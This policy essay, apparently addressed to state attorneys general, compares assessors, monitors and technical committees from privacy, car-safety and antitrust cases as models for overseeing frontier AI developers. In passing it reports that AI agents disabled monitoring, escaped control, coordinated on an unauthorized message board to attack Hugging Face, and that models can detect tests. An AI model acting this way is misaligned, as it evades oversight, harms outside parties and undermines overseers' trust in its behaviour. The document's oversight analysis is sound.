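Few people read the assessors' full reports. PwC wrote its first report on Facebook solely for the company's management and the US government. Gray notes that Facebook had to hand over the later biennial reports only if the FTC asked for them. The public got redacted copies, some through freedom-of-information requests by the privacy group EPIC.

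### Reading a policy and trying the control

An assessor can confirm that a company has a policy or test whether the policy works. In an example from Gray's paper, one reviewer reads the company's rule requiring strong passwords, while another tries to set up access with a weak one. Only the second reviewer learns whether the software enforces the rule. An outside review of Uber's data security was limited to reading documents and conducting interviews. The reviewers wrote that a technical audit was outside their scope, but still found the program "reasonably designed" to protect customers' data.

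Critics often distinguish assessments from audits. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy?* explains that an audit measures a company against predefined criteria, while an assessment certifies that the company meets a standard it set itself. *Hoofnagle on Assessing the FTC's Privacy Assessments* reports law professor Chris Hoofnagle's complaint that policymakers mistake assessments for formal audits, which lets both the FTC and the companies oversell them.

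The label matters less than these critics suggest. Gray herself thinks that a sufficiently detailed attestation would look much like an audit. An AG drafting a settlement should care more about who chooses the criteria and whether the assessor tests the controls. At a frontier developer, for example, the assessor could try to reach the internet from inside a test environment rather than only read the rule that such environments must stay offline.

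### What the Facebook assessments missed

PwC's first report and its report on the two years to February 2017 both concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were operating effectively. An app developer had collected data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, mostly in 2014, and passed much of it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that wanted psychological profiles of voters. Facebook found out in late 2015, during the period that the 2017 report covered. MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook’s practices were A-OK* reported that it was not known whether anyone had told PwC.

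Facebook may not have told PwC about the loss of tens of millions of people's data, in which case the review depended on candor that the order did little to ensure. Otherwise, PwC knew about the loss and considered it compatible with "reasonable assurance".

In PwC's partial defense, Facebook hired it to review controls, not to investigate incidents. Some controls did exist, such as Facebook's contractual right to audit outside developers. But Sandy Parakilas, a former employee, told the Guardian in 2018 that he had tried and failed to persuade senior executives to use that right. An assessor who asked how often Facebook had used it, instead of only reading the contracts, might have found the problem.

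PwC also assessed Google, under a 2011 FTC order, and Gray found similar gaps. The reviews covered seven general points, such as whether Google had a written privacy program and staff working on it. The redacted 2012 report covered the whole company in 22 pages. During the period under review, Google bypassed the privacy settings of Apple's Safari browser, for which it paid the FTC $22.5 million, but the bypass does not appear in the public version of the report. A later report excluded Motorola for more than a year after Google bought it. Gray saw no sign that Google or Facebook had mapped where users' data went, and thought it practically impossible to judge compliance without such a map.

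Her evidence has limits. She described the study as a work in progress, and she had only redacted copies of the reports, so the tests that seemed to be missing may have been redacted. IAPP noted that she had moved from the FTC to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google. It also reported that PwC's first Facebook review had covered samples of data as well as written policies. Her main criticism still holds, because the reports show that management chose the criteria. IAPP says PwC appeared to concede to the New York Times that this distinguishes an assessment from an audit.

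PwC's later work at Facebook also supports her. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reported that PwC could not complete its next assessment, which overlapped with an FTC investigation. PwC said that if it had finished, it would have concluded that the controls were not effective enough. PwC's view probably changed because it now knew where to look and had more to lose by approving the controls, not because they had collapsed since the previous review.

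A favorable report can also hurt the government's case later. In 2015 the FTC accused LifeLock, which sold identity-theft protection, of violating an earlier order. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented because she thought the agency should not fault a company's security if a third-party assessor had approved it. Gray recommends making clear that an assessment is not a safe harbor, and an AG should say so in any settlement that uses an assessor.

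### What the FTC changed from 2019

The FTC wrote stronger assessor terms into seven data-security orders in 2019, including one against the credit bureau Equifax. Law Street Media's *New FTC Data Security Orders Provide Better Guidance and Protection* traces the changes to a hearing in December 2018 and to the LabMD decision against vague orders. Andrew Smith, then head of consumer protection at the FTC, explained the changes in *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020).

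Assessors must now identify the evidence for their conclusions, including their own samples, employee interviews and documents. They must keep their working papers and give them to the FTC on request. Paul Hastings' *The US Federal Trade Commission Articulates a Strengthened Approach to Data Security* says assessors cannot withhold these papers by claiming confidentiality or attorney-client privilege. The FTC also approves the assessor and decides every two years whether to renew its approval.

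An assessor that has to show its own samples cannot rely on management's word alone. The FTC's renewal power probably matters as much, because an assessor hoping to keep a client for 20 years now has to satisfy the FTC too. In *A New Decade and New Cybersecurity Orders at the FTC*, however, Milch and Bieler (2020) observed that the FTC had dropped "reasonableness" as the standard for a company's security, and thought its replacement was not much sounder.

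After the reforms, the company still paid the assessor and normally proposed which firm to use. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to protect privacy "on the cheap". Gray suggested that the FTC hire and direct the assessor and send the company the bill. She expected the agency to worry about a federal law on how agencies receive money, though she thought it wouldn't apply. That law doesn't bind state AGs, so they could try her idea more easily, subject to their own states' budget rules.

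Facebook's second FTC order, which came with a $5 billion penalty in 2019, gives some evidence that stronger terms help. It required a privacy program covering ten areas, with an independent report after six months and then every two years. The first report found gaps and weaknesses, according to MLex's *Facebook’s comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. In 2023 the FTC cited the assessor's findings when it proposed tightening the order. This evidence is modest because any honest review of a new program would find gaps, but PwC's first report under Facebook's earlier order gave a clean opinion.

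### Marriott and the states

The states' settlement with the hotel company Marriott in October 2024 used the same basic model. Intruders had been in the reservation system of Starwood, another hotel group, since 2014. Marriott bought Starwood in 2016 but did not discover the intruders until 2018, after they had reached 131.5 million records of American guests. Marriott paid $52 million to 49 states and the District of Columbia and agreed to an independent assessment of its security program every two years for 20 years.

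The Marriott settlement names specific measures, including encryption, network segmentation and timely software patching, so an assessor can check Marriott's security against a list it did not write alone. Marriott must also assess the security of any company it acquires, which addresses the kind of gap Gray noticed in Google's treatment of Motorola.

The two-year interval suits hotels better than frontier developers, because each review would mostly describe models that customers no longer used.

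### The auditor in Meta's 2026 agreement

Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states calls its outside reviewer an auditor, and the reviewer is closer to a true auditor than the one Facebook chose for itself in 2012. Meta must agree on a qualified and independent firm with a bipartisan "State Committee" of up to six AG offices, according to Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. Meta can veto a firm but can't choose one alone, and it pays the costs.

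If the AGs can read the auditor's work plan, they can object to omissions before the audit starts instead of discovering them in the report. The FTC went further in its 2016 order against the marketing company Herbalife. Gray notes that Herbalife's compliance auditor had to get the FTC's advance approval for its planned work and budget.

Meta must give the auditor access to its staff, systems, internal documents and communications, and both raw and aggregated data. The auditor can use the raw data to recalculate Meta's figures, whereas Guidehouse had to rely on artificial data for the housing ads.

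The auditor can take concerns directly to the State Committee. Ruwitch (2026), in *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*, quotes Bonta's office as promising the auditor "expansive access to information and resources" and the right to communicate with the AGs. PwC, by contrast, addressed its reports to Facebook's management. An auditor who could contact the AGs directly could have told them about Cambridge Analytica during the reporting period, if it had found out.

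The auditor reports every year, and the public gets a summary. If the auditor identifies a material weakness, an accounting term for a serious failure of controls, Meta has to produce a corrective-action plan. The agreement sets 30-day and 90-day deadlines for corrections. Such deadlines address a common failure, in which a company learns of a problem and doesn't fix it. A US Senate subcommittee found that Equifax's own auditors had counted more than 8,500 unpatched vulnerabilities in 2015 and that the company never did a follow-up audit. Hackers broke in through an unpatched flaw in 2017.

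The auditor's other recommendations do not bind Meta. Companies would seldom sign a settlement that let an outside firm add duties, and judges might hesitate to enforce those duties. The AGs can still use a recommendation Meta ignored as evidence if something goes wrong.

| | Facebook's 2012 FTC order | Meta's 2026 agreement with the states |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | Facebook, with FTC approval | Meta and up to six AG offices, jointly |
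| Who pays | Facebook | Meta |
| What guides the review | Management's assertion and criteria | The agreement's terms and a work plan |
| Evidence | Inquiry, observation, inspection | Staff, systems, raw data, internal communications |
| Contact with the government | Report to the FTC, after the first one only on request | Auditor can raise concerns with the AGs directly |
| Frequency | After 180 days, then every two years for 20 years | Every year for five years |
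| Serious problems | No fixed deadline for correction | Correction plan, with 30- and 90-day deadlines |
| What the public sees | Redacted reports | A summary |

The older order looks better only in how long the auditor serves. Most of Meta's duties last ten years, but the auditor's term ends sooner, so in the later years the states will have to find violations themselves. The auditor also checks only whether Meta has carried out the agreed terms, not whether teenagers are safer. An AG settling with a frontier developer would face the same limit, because even a perfect audit report would be little evidence of safety if the terms were weak.

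### What an assessor of frontier models would need

The assessor would need to use the models themselves, including unreleased ones. A promise to provide "materials" or "information" may not be enough, because a company could read it as covering only documents. The settlement should expressly cover unreleased models and give the assessor versions with and without safeguards.

Records of what the company's AI agents did would probably matter even more. An assessor at OpenAI, for example, would want to know whether the company had lost control of its agents more often than it told Bonta's office. Accountants often test a control that operates many times a day by checking a few dozen examples, which is a poor way to find rare events.

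Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agent sessions in a year and loses control in 80 of them. A random sample of 60 sessions would miss all 80 about 95 percent of the time. The assessor would have to read about 3,700 sessions to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one, and a large developer probably runs far more than 100,000. The assessor therefore needs the complete logs and software to search them. The developer should also keep a copy of the logs where its agents can't alter them, since OpenAI's agents have disabled monitoring.

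Rerunning a developer's tests takes a lot of computing power. For an unreleased model, the chips will almost certainly belong to the developer, which may be reluctant to take them away from its own research, so the settlement should reserve a fixed amount of computing time for the assessor. Surprise checks would also be difficult, because the developer could see which tests the assessor ran on its machines. The assessor could instead pick a few past evaluations at random and repeat them. Because the developer would not know in advance which ones would be repeated, it would have to do all of them properly.

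The assessor's staff would need to understand both evidence and AI models. An accountant can trace a claim to a record but may not notice that a test prompt was too weak to reveal a dangerous ability. A machine-learning researcher might notice the weak prompt but forget to ask who could have edited the results.

### Who could qualify

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, is the only one of the three state frontier AI laws to require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates wanted audits in the other two, California's and New York's, but that the provisions were dropped.

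Illinois's AI safety law requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, which cannot depend on the result.

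Law firms disagree about what the audit covers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audit as an examination of model risks and mitigations. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with the section on frontier AI frameworks. This reading is narrower and probably right, since it uses the law's own words. Skadden also includes an assessment of the developer's internal controls for compliance.

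On the narrower reading, Illinois risks repeating Facebook's problem, because the developer writes the framework and the auditor checks the developer against it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as moving companies from documenting their processes to showing that the processes work as intended. An auditor could discover that a promised evaluation never took place. If the framework promised only a weak evaluation, however, the auditor could recommend a better one but would struggle to call the weak one a violation.

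California has regulated AI auditors but has not required audits. The California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026) creates a public registry of AI auditors and, from January 1, 2029, bars anyone not listed from selling or conducting a "covered" audit. Registration mostly requires disclosure. An auditor submits a description of its services, any certifications and its operating procedure, and the state must publish a notice that listing is not an endorsement.

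The rules on conduct are more useful. An auditor may not review a system or assessment that it designed or operated for the client. Nobody who worked at the company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months may take part. The auditor must report what it could not examine, including gaps in its access. This disclosure would have made PwC's Facebook reports easier to interpret. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law forbids them only from seeking or accepting a job while the audit is under way. The auditor must give its report to the client, but the law does not require anyone to give it to the AG.

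Licensed accountants can qualify more easily because California treats them as meeting its independence and competence rules if they follow their profession's standards, including those for attestation. PwC said its reviews of Facebook also followed attestation standards. But the large accounting firms do business with the companies they might audit. In 2024 PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's business products, and in 2025 Deloitte announced that it would give Anthropic's Claude to about 470,000 employees. An AG should disqualify a firm with such a deal from auditing that developer, even if the profession's rules would allow the audit.

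METR and Apollo Research have the technical knowledge, but the ban on reviewing one's own work could disqualify them. If Apollo had designed some of a developer's safety tests, it could not audit whether those tests were adequate. For the same reason, the Tester in the sample clause should not also be the assessor. A workable team might combine an accounting firm that has no commercial ties to the developer with an evaluator that has not tested its models. California requires an audit team to have the necessary skills "collectively", so its law seems to allow this.

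California may add another source of candidates. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* reports that SB 813, from the same legislative session, directs a state agency to set rules for selecting and regulating independent organizations that assess AI model risks. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". Her date seems early, since Illinois's first audits aren't due until 2028 and California's registration requirement starts in 2029.

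If Bonta and OpenAI settle in 2027, they will have to write the assessor's qualifications themselves. They could copy California's rules on self-review and disclosure of gaps, restore the 12-month ban on joining the client, and give the AG the same power the FTC has to refuse to renew a poor assessor. They should apply these rules to the whole settlement, because AB 1405 covers only audits of controls "necessary for compliance with state law", which may leave out duties that exist only in the agreement. Once the Illinois audits begin, OpenAI could also send Bonta each full report, since Illinois requires it to publish only a high-level summary.

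## Monitors and technical committees after engineering and competition cases

A monitor stays with a company for the whole term, often three years, whereas an assessor under a privacy order examines it only every year or two. The monitor has a team that can investigate what caused the misconduct as well as whether the company is keeping the promises in the agreement. Monitors also recommend changes, which the company must adopt or justify refusing. Many finish by certifying that the company has a working compliance programme. Prosecutors, regulators and judges have imposed monitors on carmakers and software companies, whose engineering problems resemble a frontier developer's more than a hotel chain's do.

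### How a monitorship works

In federal criminal cases, the company normally proposes about three candidates, and the Justice Department picks one or asks for more names. The monitor is often a former prosecutor, who hires lawyers and, where needed, engineers. Within a month or two, the monitor writes a work plan, and the company and the government comment on it. The company must give the team access to its sites, records and staff, although it can usually withhold documents protected by attorney-client privilege.

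Each review ends with a report. If the company objects that a recommendation is impractical or too expensive, it can propose another way to reach the same goal, and if the monitor disagrees, the government decides. Meta's new auditor doesn't have this government backing. Later reviews check whether the changes work, and the company pays all the costs.

### Volkswagen, General Motors and Takata

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during the test. General Motors (GM) sold cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position on the road, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags, and it hid the defect from regulators. Takata made airbag inflators that could explode and spray metal into the car.

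| | Volkswagen | General Motors | Takata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Larry Thompson, former deputy US attorney general | Bart Schwartz, former federal prosecutor | John Buretta, former senior Justice Department official |
| Who appointed him | Justice Department | Justice Department | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator |
| Started | June 2017 | October 2015 | December 2015 |
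| Mandate | The plea agreement and two consent decrees, across the group except Porsche | Safety statements, recall decisions, used-car sales | Takata's compliance and the recalls at every affected carmaker |
| Ending | Certification in September 2020, after a 90-day extension | Court dismissed the charge in September 2018 | Still reporting in December 2020, after Takata's bankruptcy |

The Volkswagen case is the most useful to a state because California took part in it. Volkswagen's *Independent monitor* explains that Thompson was both the monitor under the federal plea agreement and the auditor under consent decrees with the federal government and California. He published annual reports as auditor, but his reports as monitor went to prosecutors. California therefore has experience sharing one outside team with the federal government and getting public reports from someone who also reports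 in private.

The Truth About Cars (2020) described Thompson's access as "wild", but in his first audit report he complained that Volkswagen had withheld material on grounds of privacy and legal privilege. By the end, according to the Associated Press (2020), Volkswagen had a single code of conduct for all its businesses and a larger whistleblower system. The company's announcement, carried by Automotive World, also listed changes to technical development. These accounts come from the company. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond also reported success, but one of its partners was Thompson's deputy for emissions.

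The decrees themselves imposed the engineering changes that an outsider could check. They required Volkswagen to separate the people who certify cars from the people who develop them, and to have a third party measure emissions on the road with portable equipment. Road tests were the right remedy because the cars' software kept emissions within limits only in the laboratory. Frontier models that can detect a test pose a similar problem, so a monitor at an AI company should spend much of its time reviewing logs of ordinary use.

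The Justice Department gave GM's monitor, Schwartz, a mandate that addressed the company's failure. GM's engineers and lawyers had known of crashes that the people deciding on recalls did not properly consider, and Schwartz was to review how GM passed allegations and engineering analyses from lawsuits to those people. He also had to run an anonymous phone line for safety reports, and Automotive Fleet reported that GM expected him to keep an office at the company. It is hard to tell how much he changed, because GM had appointed a safety chief and started its own hazard-reporting programme in 2014, the year before he arrived, and the public never saw his reports.

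When Buretta became Takata's monitor, carmakers had replaced only about a quarter of the recalled inflators, according to Canadian Underwriter. Nearly two years later, 64 percent of the affected vehicles still needed repair, Claims Journal (2017) reported. NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021) reported that carmakers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million of the 67 million inflators under recall. That is a big improvement, especially since the number under recall had nearly tripled, but "accounted for" includes inflators in scrapped cars.

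The differences between carmakers are the best evidence of Buretta's influence. NHTSA found that some had doubled or tripled their completion rates, and that campaigns combining home visits, mobile repairs, texts and calls did better. Cravath (2019), Buretta's law firm, credited that kind of work with the replacement of 7.2 million airbags in a year. Carmakers that sent people door to door may have done better simply because they cared more. Still, Buretta could see what worked at one company and press the others to adopt it, which a monitor inside a single company can't do. His published findings also helped critics such as Consumers Union (2017), which cited his report to accuse many carmakers of skipping key steps.

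A state that settled with several AI developers could appoint one monitor for all of them and get the same comparison. The developers would resist, because the monitor's staff would know about each company's unreleased models while working with its rivals.

### Boeing without a monitor

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to deceive regulators about flight-control software implicated in two 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people. It deferred the prosecution for three years and let Boeing report on its own progress. Prosecutors said they had not required a monitor because the misconduct was not pervasive and senior managers had not taken part.

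Claims Journal's *Boeing Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash Case* (2025) reports that a door-sized panel blew out of a 737 Max in flight in January 2024, two days before the case would have ended. Investigators found lax controls in Boeing's factories, and the government concluded that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, accept a monitor and spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety.

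Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that plea in December 2024. He objected that it reduced his role in holding Boeing to its promises and that diversity policies would influence the choice of monitor. The Texas Lawbook reports a third objection, that Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice. The parties could have answered all three by redrafting. Instead, under a new administration, the Justice Department dropped the guilty plea and the monitor in May 2025. According to FlightGlobal, the replacement deal included another $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for victims' families and the same $455 million for compliance.

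The new agreement requires a compliance consultant chosen by Boeing. O'Connor wrote that this "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to Fortune (2025). He still dismissed the charge in November 2025, because a judge can't block a dismissal merely for disagreeing with the government about the public interest. Victims' families petitioned the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which scheduled argument for February 2026.

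Radical Compliance's *Boeing Settlement Prepares for Landing* blames O'Connor's "klutzy handling" of the case for the weaker deal. He deserves some of the blame, since his rejection of the earlier deal gave the government the chance to reconsider, but the Justice Department chose to give up the monitor. An AG who wants a monitor should settle how it will be chosen before the agreement reaches a judge, because a dispute over the method can lead to the state losing the monitor.

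A monitor might not have prevented the Boeing blowout. The panel came off because workers had left out four bolts, but the 2021 charge against the company concerned lies to regulators, and a monitor with a mandate to prevent fraud might never have visited the factory floor. A settlement with OpenAI could have the same gap if the monitor's mandate covered only what the company tells the public about its testing.

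### Microsoft, Apple and Google

The Justice Department and a group of states settled their antitrust case against Microsoft with a judgment, entered in 2002, that had a committee of three software experts check compliance. The government plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two picked the third. Microsoft had to pay the committee, give it offices on its campus, and let it read source code and interview staff. Nine states, including California, and the District of Columbia rejected the deal and asked for tougher terms, but the court gave them largely the same remedy.

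The committee's hardest job was checking Microsoft's documentation. Microsoft had to license the protocols that connected Windows computers to its servers, so that rivals' servers could connect equally well. The committee's engineers tried to write working software from the documents alone and logged each error until Microsoft fixed it. The documents were so poor that Microsoft began rewriting them in 2006, and the oversight, due to end in 2007, lasted until May 2011. The licences probably did little for competition, but the committee changed what Microsoft's engineers produced because it had documents it could test and engineers with the skill to test them.

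The judgment also barred the plaintiffs from using the committee's findings in an enforcement hearing and barred its members from testifying. This probably made Microsoft's staff more candid, but a state would have needed its own evidence to prove a violation the committee had already found. At an AI developer, a monitor may be the only outsider who has seen the logs, so an AG should insist on being able to use the monitor's findings.

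Apple and its court-appointed monitor clashed from the start. In 2013 Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise e-book prices, in a case brought by the Justice Department and 33 states and territories. She appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to review Apple's antitrust policies and training for two years. He charged $1,100 an hour and soon asked to interview Apple's top executives and directors. Apple accused him of running a roving investigation and asked the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, to stop him.

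In February 2014 the Second Circuit let Apple's monitor continue but read his mandate narrowly. He could assess Apple's policies and training, and demand documents and interviews relevant to them, but he could not look for new antitrust violations. In 2015 the court refused to disqualify him, although it criticized him for filing a declaration that supported the government's side. Later that year the Justice Department agreed to let the monitorship end, saying that Apple had improved its compliance programme without ever really cooperating. So even a hostile company may make the changes a monitor's mandate describes. The Second Circuit's narrow reading also means that an AG should not count on a judge to broaden a mandate later.

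The newest technical committee comes from the Google search case, which most states joined. In 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and created the committee to help the plaintiffs carry out the remedy. Members need expertise in fields such as software engineering, AI and data privacy, and cannot be recent Google employees. They can see source code and algorithms under a confidentiality agreement. Both sides appealed in early 2026, and the committee has not operated long enough to judge its work.

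### Cost, secrecy and capture

Companies complain most about cost. Bromwich's first bill, for about two weeks, was $138,432, and Apple protested strongly, although it took in that much revenue in well under a minute. Smaller companies have a stronger complaint. A team of 25 people working full time at an average of $300 an hour would cost about $13.5 million a year, or 2.7 percent of revenue for a developer just over SB 53's threshold. In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division told prosecutors to cap monitors' hourly rates and approve their budgets. A state could do the same, as long as the cap was high enough for the monitor to hire engineers whom AI companies also want.

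A stronger criticism of monitors is their secrecy. In 2017 the Second Circuit reversed an order to release a monitor's report on the bank HSBC, reasoning that the judge had no continuing role in supervising the bank's deferred prosecution agreement. A state can avoid that problem with a stipulated judgment that requires the monitor to file a public version and a sealed version of each report with the court.

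Monitors can also become too close to the companies they watch. The four lawyers who monitored Volkswagen, GM, Takata and Apple had all worked at the Justice Department. People in that small field may want another appointment, which depends on prosecutors and often on a company's nomination. AI evaluators face the same pressure more strongly because they cannot do their work without the developers' permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had made it slower to contest redactions, and that it had sometimes refrained from making unflattering claims.

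### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

A voluntary arrangement has already shown what a monitor could do after an incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises to work out why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. They found that the agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what it noted in the text.

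Three people produced a detailed public account within weeks, faster than most monitors finish a first report. But they came by invitation and concentrated on July 7 to 13. A monitor with a continuing mandate could have followed up on the earlier warning signs that the California Department of Justice alleges, without needing a new invitation.

METR has since proposed that developers log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or at least review those investigations. An AG could write this into a settlement almost unchanged, with the monitor choosing which incidents to investigate in depth.

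### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring outside evaluators into their offices with access like an employee's. Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly and already ran a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer, a condition Accenture does not meet.

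Anthropic's later arrangement with METR, described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, is much stronger. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the withheld text. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits.

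Of the exclusions, an AG should question the one for architecture. A monitor checking whether test environments leak has little use for architectural details, but it would need to know if a new design let a model reason in a form that people cannot read. Anthropic also gives other evaluators less favorable terms. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, in the lowest of three tiers, needs approval to publish.

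UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks get whole teams of examiners. He is right about scale, since Microsoft's committee needed several dozen staff to check documentation for one product line. Bank inspectors also work for the government and have its powers, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access.

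OpenAI announced its programme on November 16, the day Bonta sued. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out the assignments:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
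- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.

These subjects are sensible, but they leave out the isolation of test environments, which failed in July and which California's suit seeks to fix.

The access also falls short of what Sam Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,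 Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners, since nobody had forced OpenAI to act, but thought the company appeared to be retreating from Altman's pledge.

The rule about conversations matters more since October, when OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its policies on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reports, but OpenAI disputed this. SB 53's whistleblower rules don't list private evaluators among the people safety staff may report to. A settlement could close this gap by making the monitor the AG's agent for receiving such reports and forbidding the company to ask who had spoken to the monitor.

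### A monitor for a frontier developer

A judgment could turn these voluntary arrangements into duties that a developer could not drop at will. If Bonta settles with OpenAI, the Microsoft committee is a better model for the monitor's team than the car cases are, because most of the questions are technical. An engineer, a security specialist and a lawyer could direct the team. The AG should choose at least two of the three after hearing OpenAI's objections. OpenAI would want a veto to keep out anyone with ties to a competitor, but a ban on such ties would meet that concern without giving OpenAI control over the choice.

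METR is the obvious source of expertise but an awkward choice to lead, because it works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic on terms each company agreed to, and its August findings may become evidence in the lawsuit. It could supply staff while someone who does not depend on either company's goodwill signed the reports.

A carmaker can spend a month debating a recommended change to its recall process, but an attack like July's would be over by then. If the monitor finds a hole in a test environment, it should therefore be able to suspend that environment until the company closes the hole or a judge rules. No monitor at the carmakers had a comparable power over a production line. Developers would resist this power as a step towards a veto, though it would delay only one experiment and leave release decisions with the company.

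Certification would need a narrower meaning than it had at Volkswagen, where Thompson certified a programme designed to prevent and detect violations of the law. Evaluation science can't support a similar promise about models. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Redwood researcher Alex Mallen said it is very hard to conclude much from test results beyond the settings tested. A monitor could honestly certify that the isolation checks caught planted faults and that the incident log matched the raw records. Volkswagen says it got its 90-day extension partly so that it could fully test its new measures before Thompson certified them. An AI developer should have to show that its controls work throughout the training and testing of at least two new frontier models, because controls that contained one model may fail with the next.

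## Changes to boards, officers and internal controls

A settlement can also change who inside the company makes safety decisions, what information they receive and who answers for mistakes. These changes matter because a monitor leaves after a few years, while the company's directors and managers stay. AGs have already negotiated such terms with OpenAI, which accepted governance conditions from California and Delaware in October 2025 in return for the two states not opposing its restructuring. Those conditions were in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

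### How governance terms work

The simplest term makes one named person responsible for a risk. When most states settled with the opioid distributors McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen in 2021, each company had to appoint a chief officer to prevent drugs from being diverted to illegal use. The officer's staff could not report to the sales department, and their pay could not depend on opioid sales. The companies also had to block any pharmacy order above a set threshold. A similar officer at a frontier developer would be responsible for containing models during testing, would not answer to the teams that train them, and could stop a test.

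Board committees bring the same risk to directors' attention, and directors can demand answers from managers. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, also lets shareholders sue directors who make no effort to monitor a danger central to the business. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed such a suit against Boeing's directors, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the 737 Max crashes. The case settled for $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety expertise. But a committee can act only on the information it receives, and the safety committee Boeing had already created in 2019 did not prevent the 2024 blowout.

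Independent directors, who have no job at the company and no significant business with it, are supposed to find it easier to refuse the chief executive. This works less well when the board itself decides who counts as independent.

A personal certification is a signed statement by an executive that the company has complied. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their accounts. Certification is useful mainly because a careful executive will ask subordinates for evidence before signing, and so will learn of problems. Prosecutors have found it easier to punish the people who work most directly on the accounts. After an accounting fraud at the hospital company HealthSouth, five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but in 2005 a jury acquitted the chief executive, Richard Scrushy.

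SB 53 requires an anonymous reporting channel. A settlement could strengthen it by sending reports to a board committee or monitor and by listing the events that staff must escalate within hours. A committee of OpenAI's board can halt a release, but anyone with that power must learn of the danger in time to use it.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. It later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary, and in 2024 it planned to free that business from the nonprofit's control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes how Delaware AG Kathy Jennings and Bonta pressed OpenAI to change the plan. Under the revised plan, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation,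 would control OpenAI Group, a new public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose).

Bonta's terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27. The next day, Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection with closely matching commitments. The Foundation controls the company through special Class N shares. Fortune (2026) points out that it could sell its entire 26 percent equity stake and still keep control.

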